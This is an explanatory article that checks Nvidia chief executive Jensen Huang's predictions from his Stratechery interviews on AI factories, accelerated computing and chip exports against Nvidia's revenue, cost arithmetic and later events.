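# Jensen Huang's Stratechery predictions on AI factories, accelerated computing and chip exports

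## What did Huang predict in the Stratechery interviews, and how can it be checked?

Jensen Huang is a co-founder and the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips do most of the world's AI computing. Ben Thompson writes Stratechery, a newsletter about the business strategy of technology companies. He interviewed Huang four times between March 2022 and May 2025 and published the transcripts. In the interviews, Huang predicted that data centers would become factories that produce the output of AI models, and that specialised chips would take over heavy computing from general-purpose ones. He later warned that American limits on chip exports would weaken American technology without holding China back. Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, Nvidia announced that day, and its board reinstated him on November 23.

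### The interviews

Stratechery published *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence* in March 2022, shortly after Huang's keynote at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and Thompson asked Huang what he would tell people who thought AI was always ten years away and Nvidia was just making money on cryptocurrency.

Six months later Nvidia was in a slump. Demand for PC parts had fallen, and graphics cards once used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum were being resold in large numbers. Nvidia had placed orders up to a year and a half ahead because supply had been short. In Stratechery's *An Interview With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Building the Omniverse Cloud*, from September 2022, Huang called the last two quarters "fairly horrific". The US government had also just restricted sales of Nvidia's most capable chips to China.

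Thompson interviewed Huang again in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Nvidia was rushing to fill orders. Stratechery published the transcript as *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About AI's iPhone Moment*.

They first met in person in Taipei in May 2025, just after Huang's keynote at the Computex trade show. Much of Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025) is about politics. The US government had recently stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had cut down to fit earlier limits on exports to China. It had also dropped the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited advanced chip sales to most countries. A fifth conversation, Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), took place in San Jose in March 2026 and is mainly useful for checking which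 claims Huang still stood by.

### The terms

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, began as a chip for drawing video game graphics. Each pixel needs only simple arithmetic, but a screen has many pixels, so the chip does thousands of small calculations at once. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, works through a few tasks quickly. Huang told Stratechery in 2022 that a CPU core might run two threads, or separate strands of a program, while a GPU could have 10,000 in progress at once.

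Training an AI model mostly consists of repeating this kind of arithmetic over huge amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Huang uses "AI factory" to mean a data center that produces tokens.

Programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to write software for its GPUs. CUDA is free but runs only on Nvidia's chips. Huang decided early that every new chip would run the CUDA software written for older ones, so developers' programs got faster with each generation without extra work on their part. A developer who wanted to switch to another platform would have to rewrite that software.

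Accelerated computing means moving the heavy parts of a program onto GPUs or similar chips while a CPU does the rest. Huang told Stratechery in 2026 that algorithms written for CPUs run badly on GPUs, so Nvidia has to understand each application and rewrite the algorithms. The application may then run 10, 50 or 100 times faster.

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on January 25, 2026. The quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, in which Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centers, is therefore part of fiscal 2027. Both 2022 interviews fall in fiscal 2023, the March 2023 interview in fiscal 2024, and the Taipei interview in fiscal 2026.

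### The predictions

Huang's words need to be distinguished from Thompson's, because Thompson often states the bolder version of a claim. When Thompson suggested in March 2022 that all of this would run on Nvidia chips, Huang answered that a lot of it would, "we hope". The phrase "AI factories" comes from the March 2022 keynote, which Stratechery quotes at length above the interview. In the interview itself, Huang spoke of companies "producing intelligence". By May 2025, he routinely called data centers "AI factories".

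The table gives Huang's claims in his own words. He didn't say how to test any of them, so the last column is based on their plain meaning.

| Interview | Prediction | Kind | Success or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratechery, March 2022 (keynote) | "Their data centers are becoming AI factories." | Directional | Success: most new data-center spending goes on machines for AI. Failure: AI remains a side job for general-purpose servers. |
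| Stratechery, March 2022 | "every company will produce intelligence at some level" | Directional | Success: ordinary companies build or adapt models of their own. Failure: they only rent models from a few suppliers. |
| Stratechery, September 2022 | After two bad quarters, "we'll come right back" | Directional | Success: quarterly revenue soon passes its level before the slump. Failure: it stays below for years. |
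| Stratechery, September 2022 | The China limits leave "plenty of envelope to go and run our business" | Conditional on policy | Success: sales in China hold up under those limits. Failure: the limits stay the same and sales shrink anyway. |
| Stratechery, March 2023 | Capable language models on phones in "No more than ten years" | Dated | Success: by March 2033 a phone runs one without help from the cloud. |
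| Stratechery, March 2023 | "you're not going to get ten times at ISO power or ISO cost" in five years ("ISO" means equal) | Dated | Failure: by March 2028 ordinary chip progress alone gives ten times the performance for the same power and price. |
| Stratechery, March 2023 | In ten years language models can "improve by another factor of a million" | Dated | Success: a millionfold gain by March 2033, in a unit that Huang left open. |
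| Stratechery, May 2025 | In five years "we could be 100,000 times faster for agentic models" | Dated | Success: by May 2030 AI agents do the same work 100,000 times faster. |
| Stratechery, May 2025 | The AI diffusion rule "will exactly cause us to lose our lead" | Conditional on policy | Success: the rule takes effect and the US falls behind. Failure: the rule takes effect and the US stays ahead. |
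| Stratechery, May 2025 | Because of the H20 ban, "we walked away from $15 billion of sales" | Counterfactual | No direct test: the sales did not happen. |

Huang's case for accelerated computing rests mainly on two claims he made to Stratechery in March 2023. The first is that Moore's law, the long trend of cheaper and denser chips, is over. It used to give ten times the performance every five years at the same power and cost. The second is that AI improved by a factor of a million in ten years because engineers redesigned everything from the chip to the algorithm. Moore's law at its old pace would have given a factor of 100 over the same period. If both claims are right, anyone who wants much more computing has to buy accelerated systems.

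The millionfold figure also fits Huang's statement a year earlier that neural networks were doubling every six months, since twenty doublings in ten years give an increase of 1,048,576 times. But it is unclear what was doubling, and a model could gain a millionfold in size, speed or usefulness and far less in the others.

The May 2025 figure of 100,000, which Huang said "could" be reached, has a similar gap. He counted a factor of 40 for Grace Blackwell, Nvidia's newest system at the time, and supposed another 40 for the generation after it. Together these give 1,600, so the remaining factor of about 60 would have to come from later chips and from better models, which other companies mostly build. The full figure implies a doubling roughly every three and a half months, much faster than the pace of 2022.

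In March 2023 Huang expected "hundreds of millions" of applications built on language models, compared with five million in the app stores, because people would write their own. He gave no date, which makes this forecast even weaker, since it can't be proved wrong in any given year.

Huang told Stratechery in 2025 that he had described the present about five years earlier, in vocabulary that "wasn't as precise" but with a consistent direction. That is probably fair, but a directional prediction, which leaves out the size or speed of change, can look exact afterwards because listeners fill in the details they now know.

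Timing is a harder test of Huang's predictions than direction. He had the direction right, but he missed both the fall in demand in 2022 and the surge that followed. Nvidia sold far less than it had expected that year and wrote down the value of both data-center and gaming products. A few months later, ChatGPT set off a rush for the same kind of data-center hardware. "I think we were all surprised by how effective ChatGPT was," Huang said in March 2023.

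Predictions that depend on a policy are hard to grade because the policy may never happen. The diffusion rule is the clearest example. Huang said it would make America lose its lead, and the government withdrew it that same month. If American companies are still ahead in 2030, Huang can credit the withdrawal, and a defender of the rule can say they would have stayed ahead under the rule too. Huang's reasoning can still be checked. He argued that a computing platform with more users attracts more developers, whose software then attracts more users, so shutting countries out of American technology would give this advantage to a competing platform. Evidence on whether excluded buyers switch to Chinese chips would help test that argument.

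Huang's figure of $15 billion in lost sales may be a good estimate, but it is the seller's own, and it can't be checked directly because the sales never happened. In the same answer he said that Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion of H20 inventory, which anyone can check in the company's accounts. Estimating the lost sales requires assumptions about how many chips Chinese customers would have bought, over what period (Huang gave none), and how many of those orders would have gone to Huawei, the main Chinese rival, anyway. It also requires assuming that Beijing would have allowed the purchases, and by March 2026 Huang was telling Stratechery that he was not surprised to find the Chinese government in the way.

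### Huang's interest and Thompson's agreement

Huang sells the product whose demand he predicts. "Now, compute is revenue," he said in Nvidia's second-quarter results in August 2026, meaning that customers who buy computing power can turn it into income. The claim may well be true, but it also promotes Nvidia's products.

The larger complication is that Nvidia can help make the forecasts come true. It had to do so from the start. When it first made its graphics chips programmable, no software used the feature, which only made the chips more expensive to produce. Nvidia then wrote the compilers and libraries, courted developers and even helped market their programs to create demand for the hardware. Huang's forecasts are also partly requests for suppliers and customers to prepare. He told Stratechery in March 2023 that he lays out Nvidia's direction openly because its partners need time to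 get ready.

More recently, Nvidia has used its own credit to support demand. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that the company's annual filing includes $3.5 billion in guarantees to early-stage companies for "land, power, and shell" (the shell is the data-center building). With such a guarantee, a young company can get a site that its own finances might not support, and it then needs chips. The guarantees are too small relative to Nvidia's revenue to explain much of the boom, but they mean that a new AI data center is not always independent evidence that Huang was right. Use of the term "AI factories" is not always independent evidence either, because Nvidia has used it since the first quarter of fiscal 2027 to describe one of its own revenue categories.

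Thompson's position matters most for the claims about exports, because he and Huang agreed on chip controls. In May 2025 he told Huang, "For the record, I agree with you," and called it backwards to restrict chips while letting China buy the equipment to make them. Thompson is a well-prepared interviewer and does press Huang on business. In March 2023 he asked how Nvidia could be writing off future chip orders in the middle of a supposed explosion in AI.

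Thompson raised this concern first, telling Huang in September 2022 that he worried the limits would give a whole market a reason to leave CUDA. Huang replied that the restrictions were workable and did not address the concern. By May 2025, it was central to his own argument. The transcripts are good evidence of what Huang believed, or at least wanted people to believe, but neither man argued in Taipei that slowing China's access to computing might be worth the lost sales.

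## Did data centers move to accelerated computing, and did Nvidia's revenue follow?

More than half of the money spent on servers goes to machines with GPUs, and Nvidia's data-center revenue grew eighteenfold between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2026. Huang was right about both the move to accelerated computing and Nvidia's growth. But companies bought most of those machines to train and run AI models, a new kind of work, while Huang's argument covered all heavy computing, including the work that data centers already did on CPUs.

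### Huang's argument

In March 2023, Huang illustrated Moore's law to Stratechery with his first PC, a Gateway that cost about $1,000. He said a PC still costs about that and draws a couple of hundred watts, but is far faster. For decades, a company with a slow program could wait for a faster processor. If ordinary chips no longer improve tenfold every five years, that company must buy more machines and power, or change how it computes.

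Huang had used the tenfold figure for years. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes him saying in a 2018 keynote that Nvidia's GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25 times in five years, compared with ten times for Moore's law.

Huang's claim that Moore's law is over is too strong. In *Jensen Huang*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the current pace of improvement at about 25% a year. That compounds to a factor of three in five years, while a factor of ten would need 58% a year. Huang is also imprecise about the old pace. In March 2022 he told Stratechery that Moore's law meant doubling every two years, which gives a factor of less than six in five years. Whether the old five-year gain was tenfold or just under sixfold, ordinary chips now improve much more slowly, which is enough to support his argument.

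The missing gains have to come from redesigning hardware and software. Huang said in the same interview that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, needed its own processor, compiler, libraries and programming frameworks. Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits for neural network arithmetic, to its GPUs, and he claimed that the new GPUs were a thousand times better at deep learning than the first ones. In September 2022 he gave Stratechery examples from outside AI. A quantum computer simulator ran 900 times faster for Amazon, and an analysis of a graph database, which stores connections between people or things, took an hour instead of a week. Huang sells these chips and was citing the best cases, and programs that consist of one decision after another gain much less.

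Amdahl's Law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a GPU speeds up a share p of a job by a factor s, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a job takes 100 minutes on a CPU and a GPU can do 95 of those minutes' work 50 times faster, that part shrinks to 1.9 minutes. The other 5 minutes don't change, so the whole job takes 6.9 minutes and runs about 14.5 times faster. The CPU now accounts for almost three quarters of the running time. Doubling the GPU's speed would raise the overall speedup only to 16.8 times, while doubling the CPU's speed would raise it to 22.7. With the original CPU, no GPU could raise the overall speedup above 20 times.

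This is why Nvidia buys the most expensive CPUs for its own systems. A slow one "holds back millions of dollars of chips", Huang told Stratechery in March 2026. (In his next answer he said that "Amdahl's Law is over", almost certainly a slip for Moore's law, since he had just said that Nvidia didn't want to violate Amdahl's.)

### The revenue

The table gives Nvidia's published results, in billions of dollars, for each fiscal year, the quarters of the first four interviews, and the latest quarter.

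| Period | Data-center revenue | Total revenue | Data-center share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 10.6 | 26.9 | 39% |
| Fiscal 2023 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 56% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 47.5 | 60.9 | 78% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 115.2 | 130.5 | 88% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 193.7 | 215.9 | 90% |
| Quarter of the March 2022 interview | 3.75 | 8.29 | 45% |
| Quarter of the September 2022 interview | 3.83 | 5.93 | 65% |
| Quarter of the March 2023 interview | 4.28 | 7.19 | 60% |
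| Quarter of the May 2025 interview | 41.1 | 46.7 | 88% |
| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | 107.6 | 115.8 | 93% |

Data-center revenue barely changed in the year after Huang's "AI factories" keynote. It then rose almost tenfold between the third interview and the fourth, and by October 2026 it was 25 times its March 2023 level. Everything else Nvidia sells, including gaming chips, brought in about $8.2 billion in the latest quarter (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Nvidia forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter.

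Since the start of fiscal 2027, Nvidia has divided data-center revenue into sales to hyperscalers and sales to everyone else. The totals are still comparable with earlier ones. Nvidia reports 110% growth over the year to October 2026, which implies $51.2 billion a year earlier, the figure it published at the time. It doesn't report training and inference separately, as Blackwood notes, so readers can't tell from the accounts how much of the hardware produces answers for paying users.

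### What Huang missed in 2022

Huang told Thompson in September 2022 that Nvidia would "come right back" from its slump. Total revenue reached $13.5 billion in the quarter to July 2023, above the quarterly revenue of $8.29 billion before the slump. Huang was relying on a new generation of products, and one of them, the Hopper data-center chip, brought in much of the money, though it sold so well because of ChatGPT.

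Huang told Stratechery that before the slump, Nvidia had placed orders far in advance as a company with sales of almost $10 billion a quarter, and that demand fell while those orders were outstanding. "I don't think we could have seen it," he said.

When Thompson asked about the write-offs of future orders in March 2023, Huang told Stratechery that the chips' age was part of the reason. Nvidia had expected to sell a lot of Ampere chips in 2022, but customers building language models now wanted Hopper, the next generation, so Nvidia could have too many older chips even during a boom.

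Nvidia runs the same risk today, with much larger sums. Patel cited almost $100 billion of purchase commitments for chips, memory and packaging, and a projection of $250 billion from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's cost of sales in the October 2026 quarter was about $29 billion, or about 25% of its revenue. At that rate, $100 billion covers roughly ten months of supply and $250 billion more than two years. Rivals can't easily get those components, so the commitments protect Nvidia while demand grows. If demand fell, Nvidia could have to write down much more than it did in 2022.

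Huang's choice of indicators in September 2022 looks odd now. When Thompson asked how he would know that Nvidia was becoming more than a gaming company, Huang pointed first to software adoption. Triton, a program for running finished AI models, had 35,000 companies as users, three times as many as a year before, and he called this kind of growth probably the best early sign of success in the next six months to a year. For robots and self-driving cars, he named sales of Orin, Nvidia's robotics chip. ChatGPT came out two months later. Triton's growth was at least a sign of interest in inference, but Orin sales were a poor guide to what followed, because Orin belongs to a part of the business that now brings in only 7% of revenue.

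### The enterprise decade

In the same interview, Huang said researchers had spent the first decade of modern AI inventing and enlarging models. The second, he said, would be "about the application of AI on an enterprise scale", and Nvidia had brought in the consulting firm Deloitte to help it reach 100,000 or even 250,000 companies. His reason, which was correct, was that language models could take on a hard problem at almost any company.

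Under Nvidia's new sales breakdown, hyperscalers reportedly accounted for $60.1 billion in the October 2026 quarter, and AI clouds, industry and enterprise for $47.5 billion. Direct sales to ordinary companies can be no higher than the second figure and are probably well below it, because it includes specialist clouds that rent GPUs to AI developers. Direct enterprise sales are therefore a minority of Nvidia's business.

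But the split is by buyer, and companies can use chips without buying them. When Patel said the five biggest customers made up 60% of Nvidia's revenue, Huang replied that most of those chips serve the clouds' outside customers. Patel thought these customers were mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers. Huang disagreed, pointing to tens of thousands of AI companies. Neither gave figures for how much each group rents. Even if Patel is right, a bank that pays Anthropic for a model is still an enterprise using AI.

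Huang's prediction may well hold in that sense, and it has until 2032 to come true. He described companies adopting Nvidia's software and building their own systems with its help, but this has happened more slowly. As late as May 2025, he told Stratechery that this was "the beginning of the ecosystem" for business agents and factory robots.

### Old work and new work

Measured by server spending, Huang's prediction that data centers would move to accelerated computing came true. The market-research firm IDC estimated that servers with a built-in GPU brought in more than half of all server revenue in 2024. Spending is a better measure of the shift than Nvidia's growth, since one company can grow by taking sales from others. But it overstates how much the computing itself changed, because GPU servers cost many times as much as ordinary ones, and a data center could spend most of its budget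 on them while most of its machines remained conventional.

The new spending also came mainly from AI, and much less from moving older programs off CPUs. Huang insists that accelerated computing is broader than AI, and gave Patel the examples of molecular dynamics, fluid dynamics and data processing. Patel answered that Nvidia doesn't make $60 billion a quarter from pharmaceuticals and quantum research. The timing supports Patel, because no change in a field like fluid dynamics in 2023 could explain a tenfold rise in sales.

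In March 2026, much of the older work had still not moved to accelerated computing. Huang opened that month's keynote with a partnership with IBM on data processing. He told Stratechery that the world's software needed to be accelerated as fast as possible, because AI agents would query databases and run design tools much faster than people do. If he is right, AI will cause the shift that he once expected the slowing of Moore's law to force.

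Agents have raised the demand for CPUs. When an agent looks something up in a database or clicks through a website, the tool it uses runs on a CPU, and an expensive GPU may sit idle until the result comes back. Cloud companies used to want CPUs with hundreds of cores, because they rent them out by the core and the speed of each one matters less. Nvidia designed its Vera CPU for fast single cores instead, and now sells whole racks of them. This demand is consistent with Huang's case for accelerated computing, because the faster the GPU, the more the remaining CPU work matters, as Amdahl's Law implies. It would count against Huang if companies moved heavy calculation back to CPUs, but he described no such shift. He also gave no sales figures for Vera.

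### Other companies' chips

Google's TPU, or tensor processing unit, is a chip designed to multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in AI. TPUs are a form of accelerated computing, so every TPU that replaces a CPU supports Huang's prediction about data centers, even though Nvidia earns nothing from it.

Patel pointed out that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, two of the three leading models by his count, had been trained on TPUs, and that Anthropic had just signed up for several gigawatts more. "Anthropic is a unique instance, not a trend," Huang replied. He said that without Anthropic, neither TPUs nor Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, would be growing. That is hard to accept for TPUs, because Google runs most of its own AI on them and its needs are growing too. His claim may be more accurate for outside customers. OpenAI has a deal with the chipmaker AMD and is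 developing its own chip, but Huang said it still relied overwhelmingly on Nvidia.

The technical dispute is over how much AI models will keep changing, because specialised chips gain if model designs settle. Patel's friends in AI research told him that a GPU uses chip space for scheduling and switching between tasks, which predictable multiplication doesn't need. Huang answered that researchers keep inventing new kinds of model, and only a programmable chip can run whatever they come up with. In March 2022 he told Stratechery that a chip that does one thing is always more efficient, but that Nvidia made its graphics chips programmable because single-purpose ones would become a cheap commodity.

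Nvidia has hedged a little by licensing technology from Groq, a start-up whose chips produce tokens with very little delay, and hiring its team. Thompson reminded Huang that a year earlier Huang had presented Nvidia's GPUs as good for every kind of inference. Huang told Stratechery that they still cover the whole range better than any other system, but that Groq's design extends that range at the fastest end.

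Patel suggested that a rival chip only has to be "not more than 70% worse", since about 70% of what customers pay Nvidia is margin. Huang countered that the firms that help design custom chips earn margins of around 65% themselves. If both chips cost $30 to make, the Nvidia chip would sell for $100 and the custom one for about $86, a modest saving for a lot of engineering. Large AI developers can also write their own low-level code, so they depend on CUDA less than small companies do. Huang answered that Nvidia's engineers often double the speed of a lab's software, which is a reason to stay with Nvidia, but a weaker one than having no alternative.

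### The cloud services

One of Huang's two plans to sell computing as a service relied on Omniverse, Nvidia's software for building shared 3D worlds, such as an exact digital copy of a factory. In September 2022 he wanted to put the Omniverse database in every major cloud, charge for it much as the data company Snowflake charges, and license simulation engines to industrial customers. He promised Stratechery that he would talk about Omniverse Cloud "a lot" in their next interview, but the subject of that interview was ChatGPT. When he listed Nvidia's platforms for Thompson in March 2026, he named the CUDA software, the computing systems and the AI factory, but not Omniverse.

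DGX Cloud, announced in March 2023, let companies rent supercomputers from Nvidia that were housed in Oracle, Microsoft or Google data centers. Huang called it the "most significant business model extension we've ever had". He also told Stratechery at the time that 80% of the world should go straight to an ordinary cloud company, and that Nvidia was not trying to become the fifth big one. Three years later, Thompson asked whether Nvidia would always stay out of selling finished services. Huang replied, "We're not a service provider," and said that would "always be the case".

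### Nvidia's money in its customers

Nvidia now pays other companies to build clouds. According to reports that Patel put to Huang, it has invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion in Anthropic and $2 billion in the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and guarantees up to $6.3 billion more for CoreWeave. Critics object that some of Nvidia's revenue is its own money coming back, because Nvidia invests in a lab, the lab rents computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys Nvidia's chips.

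The three investments have a limited direct effect on Nvidia's revenue. They add up to $42 billion, about a fifth of what Nvidia took in during the six months to October 2026, and the labs won't spend all of it on Nvidia's chips or spend it that quickly. The indirect effect could be larger. Lenders are more willing to finance a company that Nvidia backs, so one dollar from Nvidia may support several dollars of orders.

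Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from Huang himself, who regards investment as a way to win orders. He told Patel that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. He also said Nvidia lost Anthropic's early business because Google and Amazon made huge investments in Anthropic, which used their chips in return. He called Nvidia's failure to do the same a mistake he would not repeat.

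Huang defends Nvidia's investments in AI labs by saying the demand came first. He says the labs needed billions that venture capitalists would never provide, the world was short of GPUs anyway, and Nvidia wants to do as little financing as possible. This explains why Nvidia invests, but not how much it would sell if it stopped investing. That depends on whether the labs' own customers pay enough to cover the cost of the computing, which we can't tell from Nvidia's accounts.

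*SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) gathers reports from November 2026 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was looking into possible accounting issues at Nvidia and whether its disclosures had misled investors. Reporters could not establish which issues it was examining. The inquiry was at an early stage and might end without charges, and an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing.

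Press reports drew attention to Nvidia's 2025 decision to assign sales to the country of the customer's headquarters instead of the billing address, and Singapore no longer appeared in its breakdown. Sales booked there had risen 70% to $104 billion by then, Dina reports, citing the Financial Times. The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) adds that nobody outside the inquiry knew whether it concerned this change. Moving a sale from one country to another doesn't change total revenue. The revenue series would be wrong only if Nvidia had counted sales it shouldn't have or counted sales in the wrong period, and none of these reports alleged either.

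## What is an AI factory, and do Huang's figures for it hold up?

Huang now uses "AI factory" to mean a data center that turns electricity into tokens for sale. His argument that its owner should buy the most efficient chips is sound, though his 2026 figures support it less strongly than his 2025 ones. His figure of a 100,000-fold speedup in five years is far beyond what hardware alone is delivering. He expects companies to pay for AI out of their wage bills, but it is not yet clear whether they will.

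### From data to tokens

In the March 2022 keynote that Stratechery quotes, Huang described an AI factory as turning data into a model. Companies were "processing and refining their data, making AI software", and a company would have a factory because it had data. His example was a recommender system, which picks the few things worth showing on a phone from the trillion on the internet.

A year later, after ChatGPT, Huang told Stratechery that demand for inference had "gone through the roof". By May 2025 the raw material was power. "100 megawatts is 100 megawatts," he told Stratechery, so the operator's job is to get as many tokens as possible out of it. Put as a formula:

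income per second = power in watts × tokens per joule × average price per token

A watt is one joule per second, so Huang's "throughput per watt" means tokens per joule. He talks about it so much because the operator can't easily change the site's power supply once it is built. Revenue per token varies enormously, since some users pay nothing and others might pay $1,000 or $10,000 a month. Huang said he would hire an AI agent for $100,000 a year "in a heartbeat" if it made a $500,000 employee more productive.

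The change made the idea easier to defend because it no longer implies, as it did in 2022, that ordinary companies would run their own factories. The 2025 version works just as well if a few companies own all the factories and sell the tokens.

### Total output against speed

To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it can use them for many users at once. Tom's Hardware, a computer news site, explains that a GPU therefore produces the most tokens when it serves many users together. Each user then waits longer. Suppose a GPU gives a single user 200 tokens a second. With 50 users it might give each one 40, so total output rises to 2,000 tokens a second, but every answer takes five times as long.

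Engineers plot the best available combinations as a curve, with speed for each user on one axis and total output on the other. Huang said in 2025 that it's easy to build a system for either end of this curve but hard to build one that does well all along it. An operator needs the whole range, because the mix of free and paying users keeps changing, and a machine that suits only one group will sometimes stand idle. He wanted one architecture, so that work could move freely between machines.

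Inference also has two stages, which place different demands on a chip. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the context, including the question, the earlier conversation and any attached PDFs. It can process all of that text at once, so the limit is how fast the chip does arithmetic. In the second, called decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the parameters and the stored results of the context from memory again, so memory speed usually matters more. A long contract needs much more prefill than a quick follow-up question, and a model that reasons step by step spends a long time in decode.

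Nvidia's Dynamo software runs the two stages on different groups of GPUs and adjusts the split as the load changes. Nvidia released version 1.0 as open source in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces platform for large-scale AI training and inference* (2026). Huang calls it the operating system of the AI factory, and Verdict lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle among the cloud companies that support it.

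It is hard to say how much Dynamo adds. Nvidia's *AI Inference* cites a throughput gain of up to seven times on some models, but that figure compares Dynamo on a rack of 72 linked GPUs with systems built around a different Nvidia product, so it mixes the software's effect with the hardware's. SemiAnalysis also names several other programs that do one of Dynamo's jobs, which is to send each conversation to the machine that already holds its context.

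### Groq

Ten months after the Taipei interview, Nvidia had a second chip architecture, Groq's, alongside its GPUs. Groq's chips are faster but produce less total output, a trade-off that Huang told Stratechery in March 2026 coding agents had made worthwhile. Engineers cost several hundred thousand dollars a year, and he said he would "absolutely" pay for a service that let their agents write code ten times faster. Nvidia's GPUs still do the prefill and the part of decode called attention, in which the model weighs the earlier text. Groq's chips do other parts of decode.

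Huang also said a company shouldn't buy Groq's chips if two thirds of its users pay nothing, because the chips add expense and take power that could serve those users. He said the chips can raise income for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, whose customers want more and faster tokens than it can supply.

Huang argued in 2025 that specialised machines would be underused. That claim still holds for most of the range but fails at the top, and he now accepts such machines where speed commands a high enough price. This follows from his own account of the factory, since a higher price per token can make up for fewer tokens per joule. The correction was still expensive. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* puts the Groq deal at $20 billion.

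Huang presented it as consistent with his earlier views, and said everyone should have known from the launch of Dynamo in March 2025 that he was thinking about splitting inference across different kinds of chips. But he also said that Nvidia started working with Groq perhaps six months before the deal, which came around Christmas 2025. By that account, the work began after the Taipei interview, in which he warned against fragmenting the architecture.

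Researchers in Edinburgh and London have since built a benchmark that runs realistic agent tasks on chips from Nvidia, AMD and two newer companies. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) reports that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same." This supports Huang's 2026 position more than his 2025 one.

### What a gigawatt costs

In May 2025, Thompson asked whether efficiency matters less where power is plentiful, as in the Gulf states. Huang answered that for less efficient chips, sometimes "even free is not cheap enough." In his example, a one-gigawatt site costs $30 billion for land, power, the building and operation, plus $50 billion for computing equipment. A rival whose chips have half the performance per watt would need two such sites to produce the same number of tokens, so it would spend $60 billion before buying any chips.

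In his own example free chips would be cheap enough, because $60 billion is less than the $80 billion that the Nvidia site costs. The rival's equipment has to cost no more than $10 billion a gigawatt, a fifth of Nvidia's price. In general, if the rival has a fraction r of Nvidia's performance per watt, it needs 1/r sites, and it breaks even when

equipment cost per gigawatt = 80r − 30 (in billions of dollars)

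This reaches zero at r = 0.375. Below 37.5% of Nvidia's performance per watt, free chips lose.

In March 2026 Huang gave Stratechery lower figures. He said a gigawatt factory costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which $15 billion to $17 billion is for land, power and the building. Using the midpoints, $55 billion and $16 billion, the formula becomes 55r − 16.

| Rival's performance per watt, compared with Nvidia's | Break-even equipment cost per gigawatt, 2025 figures | Break-even equipment cost per gigawatt, 2026 figures |
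|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 billion | $39 billion |
| 75% | $30 billion | $25.3 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $11.5 billion |
| 37.5% | $0 | $4.6 billion |
| 29% | Loses even if free | About $0 |

The 2026 figures weaken Huang's case, but part of the difference comes from leaving out operating costs. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $3 billion over five years at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A rival with half the performance would pay twice that for the same output. With electricity included, the break-even cost for that rival falls back to about $10 billion, and even free chips would be the more expensive choice if they delivered less than 33% of the performance.

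A company that makes its own chips might be able to supply equipment that cheaply. Nvidia's cost of sales is about a quarter of its revenue, and a quarter of $39 billion is just under $10 billion. This estimate is rough because a site also contains equipment from suppliers with much thinner margins, but it suggests that chips half as efficient as Nvidia's are worth using only at about the cost of making them.

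Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost far less per gigawatt than the sites Huang describes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts its capital cost at $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts, or $32 billion a gigawatt. Amazon filled it with its own Trainium chips, so it's a poor check on the price of an Nvidia site but a good example of the kind of rival Huang describes. At 58% of the 2026 price, it costs less to build per token of output than an Nvidia site if its chips produce more than 58% as many tokens per watt. Huang's 2025 total is a worse comparison because it includes operating costs.

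The example also overstates the case against free chips in one way and understates it in another. Buildings and power lines outlast chips. If the $16 billion of infrastructure serves two generations of equipment, each generation should bear only $8 billion of it, and free chips cost more per token only if they produce less than 17% as many tokens as Nvidia's. But Huang assumed that the rival can get a second site. If it can't, it produces half the tokens and earns half the income. Free chips save $39 billion, so they are the worse choice if the Nvidia site would earn more than $78 billion over the life of its equipment.

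That second version is probably the better argument for Nvidia, since Huang said in March 2026 that he most wanted land, power and buildings to be ready sooner. But he also thought chips were about as scarce as everything else, and a company that can't get enough Nvidia chips will use less efficient ones rather than leave a building empty.

### The growth claims

The doubling every six months that Huang described to Stratechery in 2022 is a fourfold increase each year, while his 100,000-fold speedup for agents in five years is tenfold.

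The older claim holds up well for the computing that goes into the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. Faster chips account for only part of this growth. By Huang's own numbers, better GPUs contributed a factor of a thousand to the millionfold gain in the decade to 2022, or roughly a doubling every year. The rest came from using more chips and better software.

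The world's total computing capacity can double without any chip getting faster. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The factor was about six in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip went on sale in volume. Growth may have slowed further since, or buyers may have been between chip generations.

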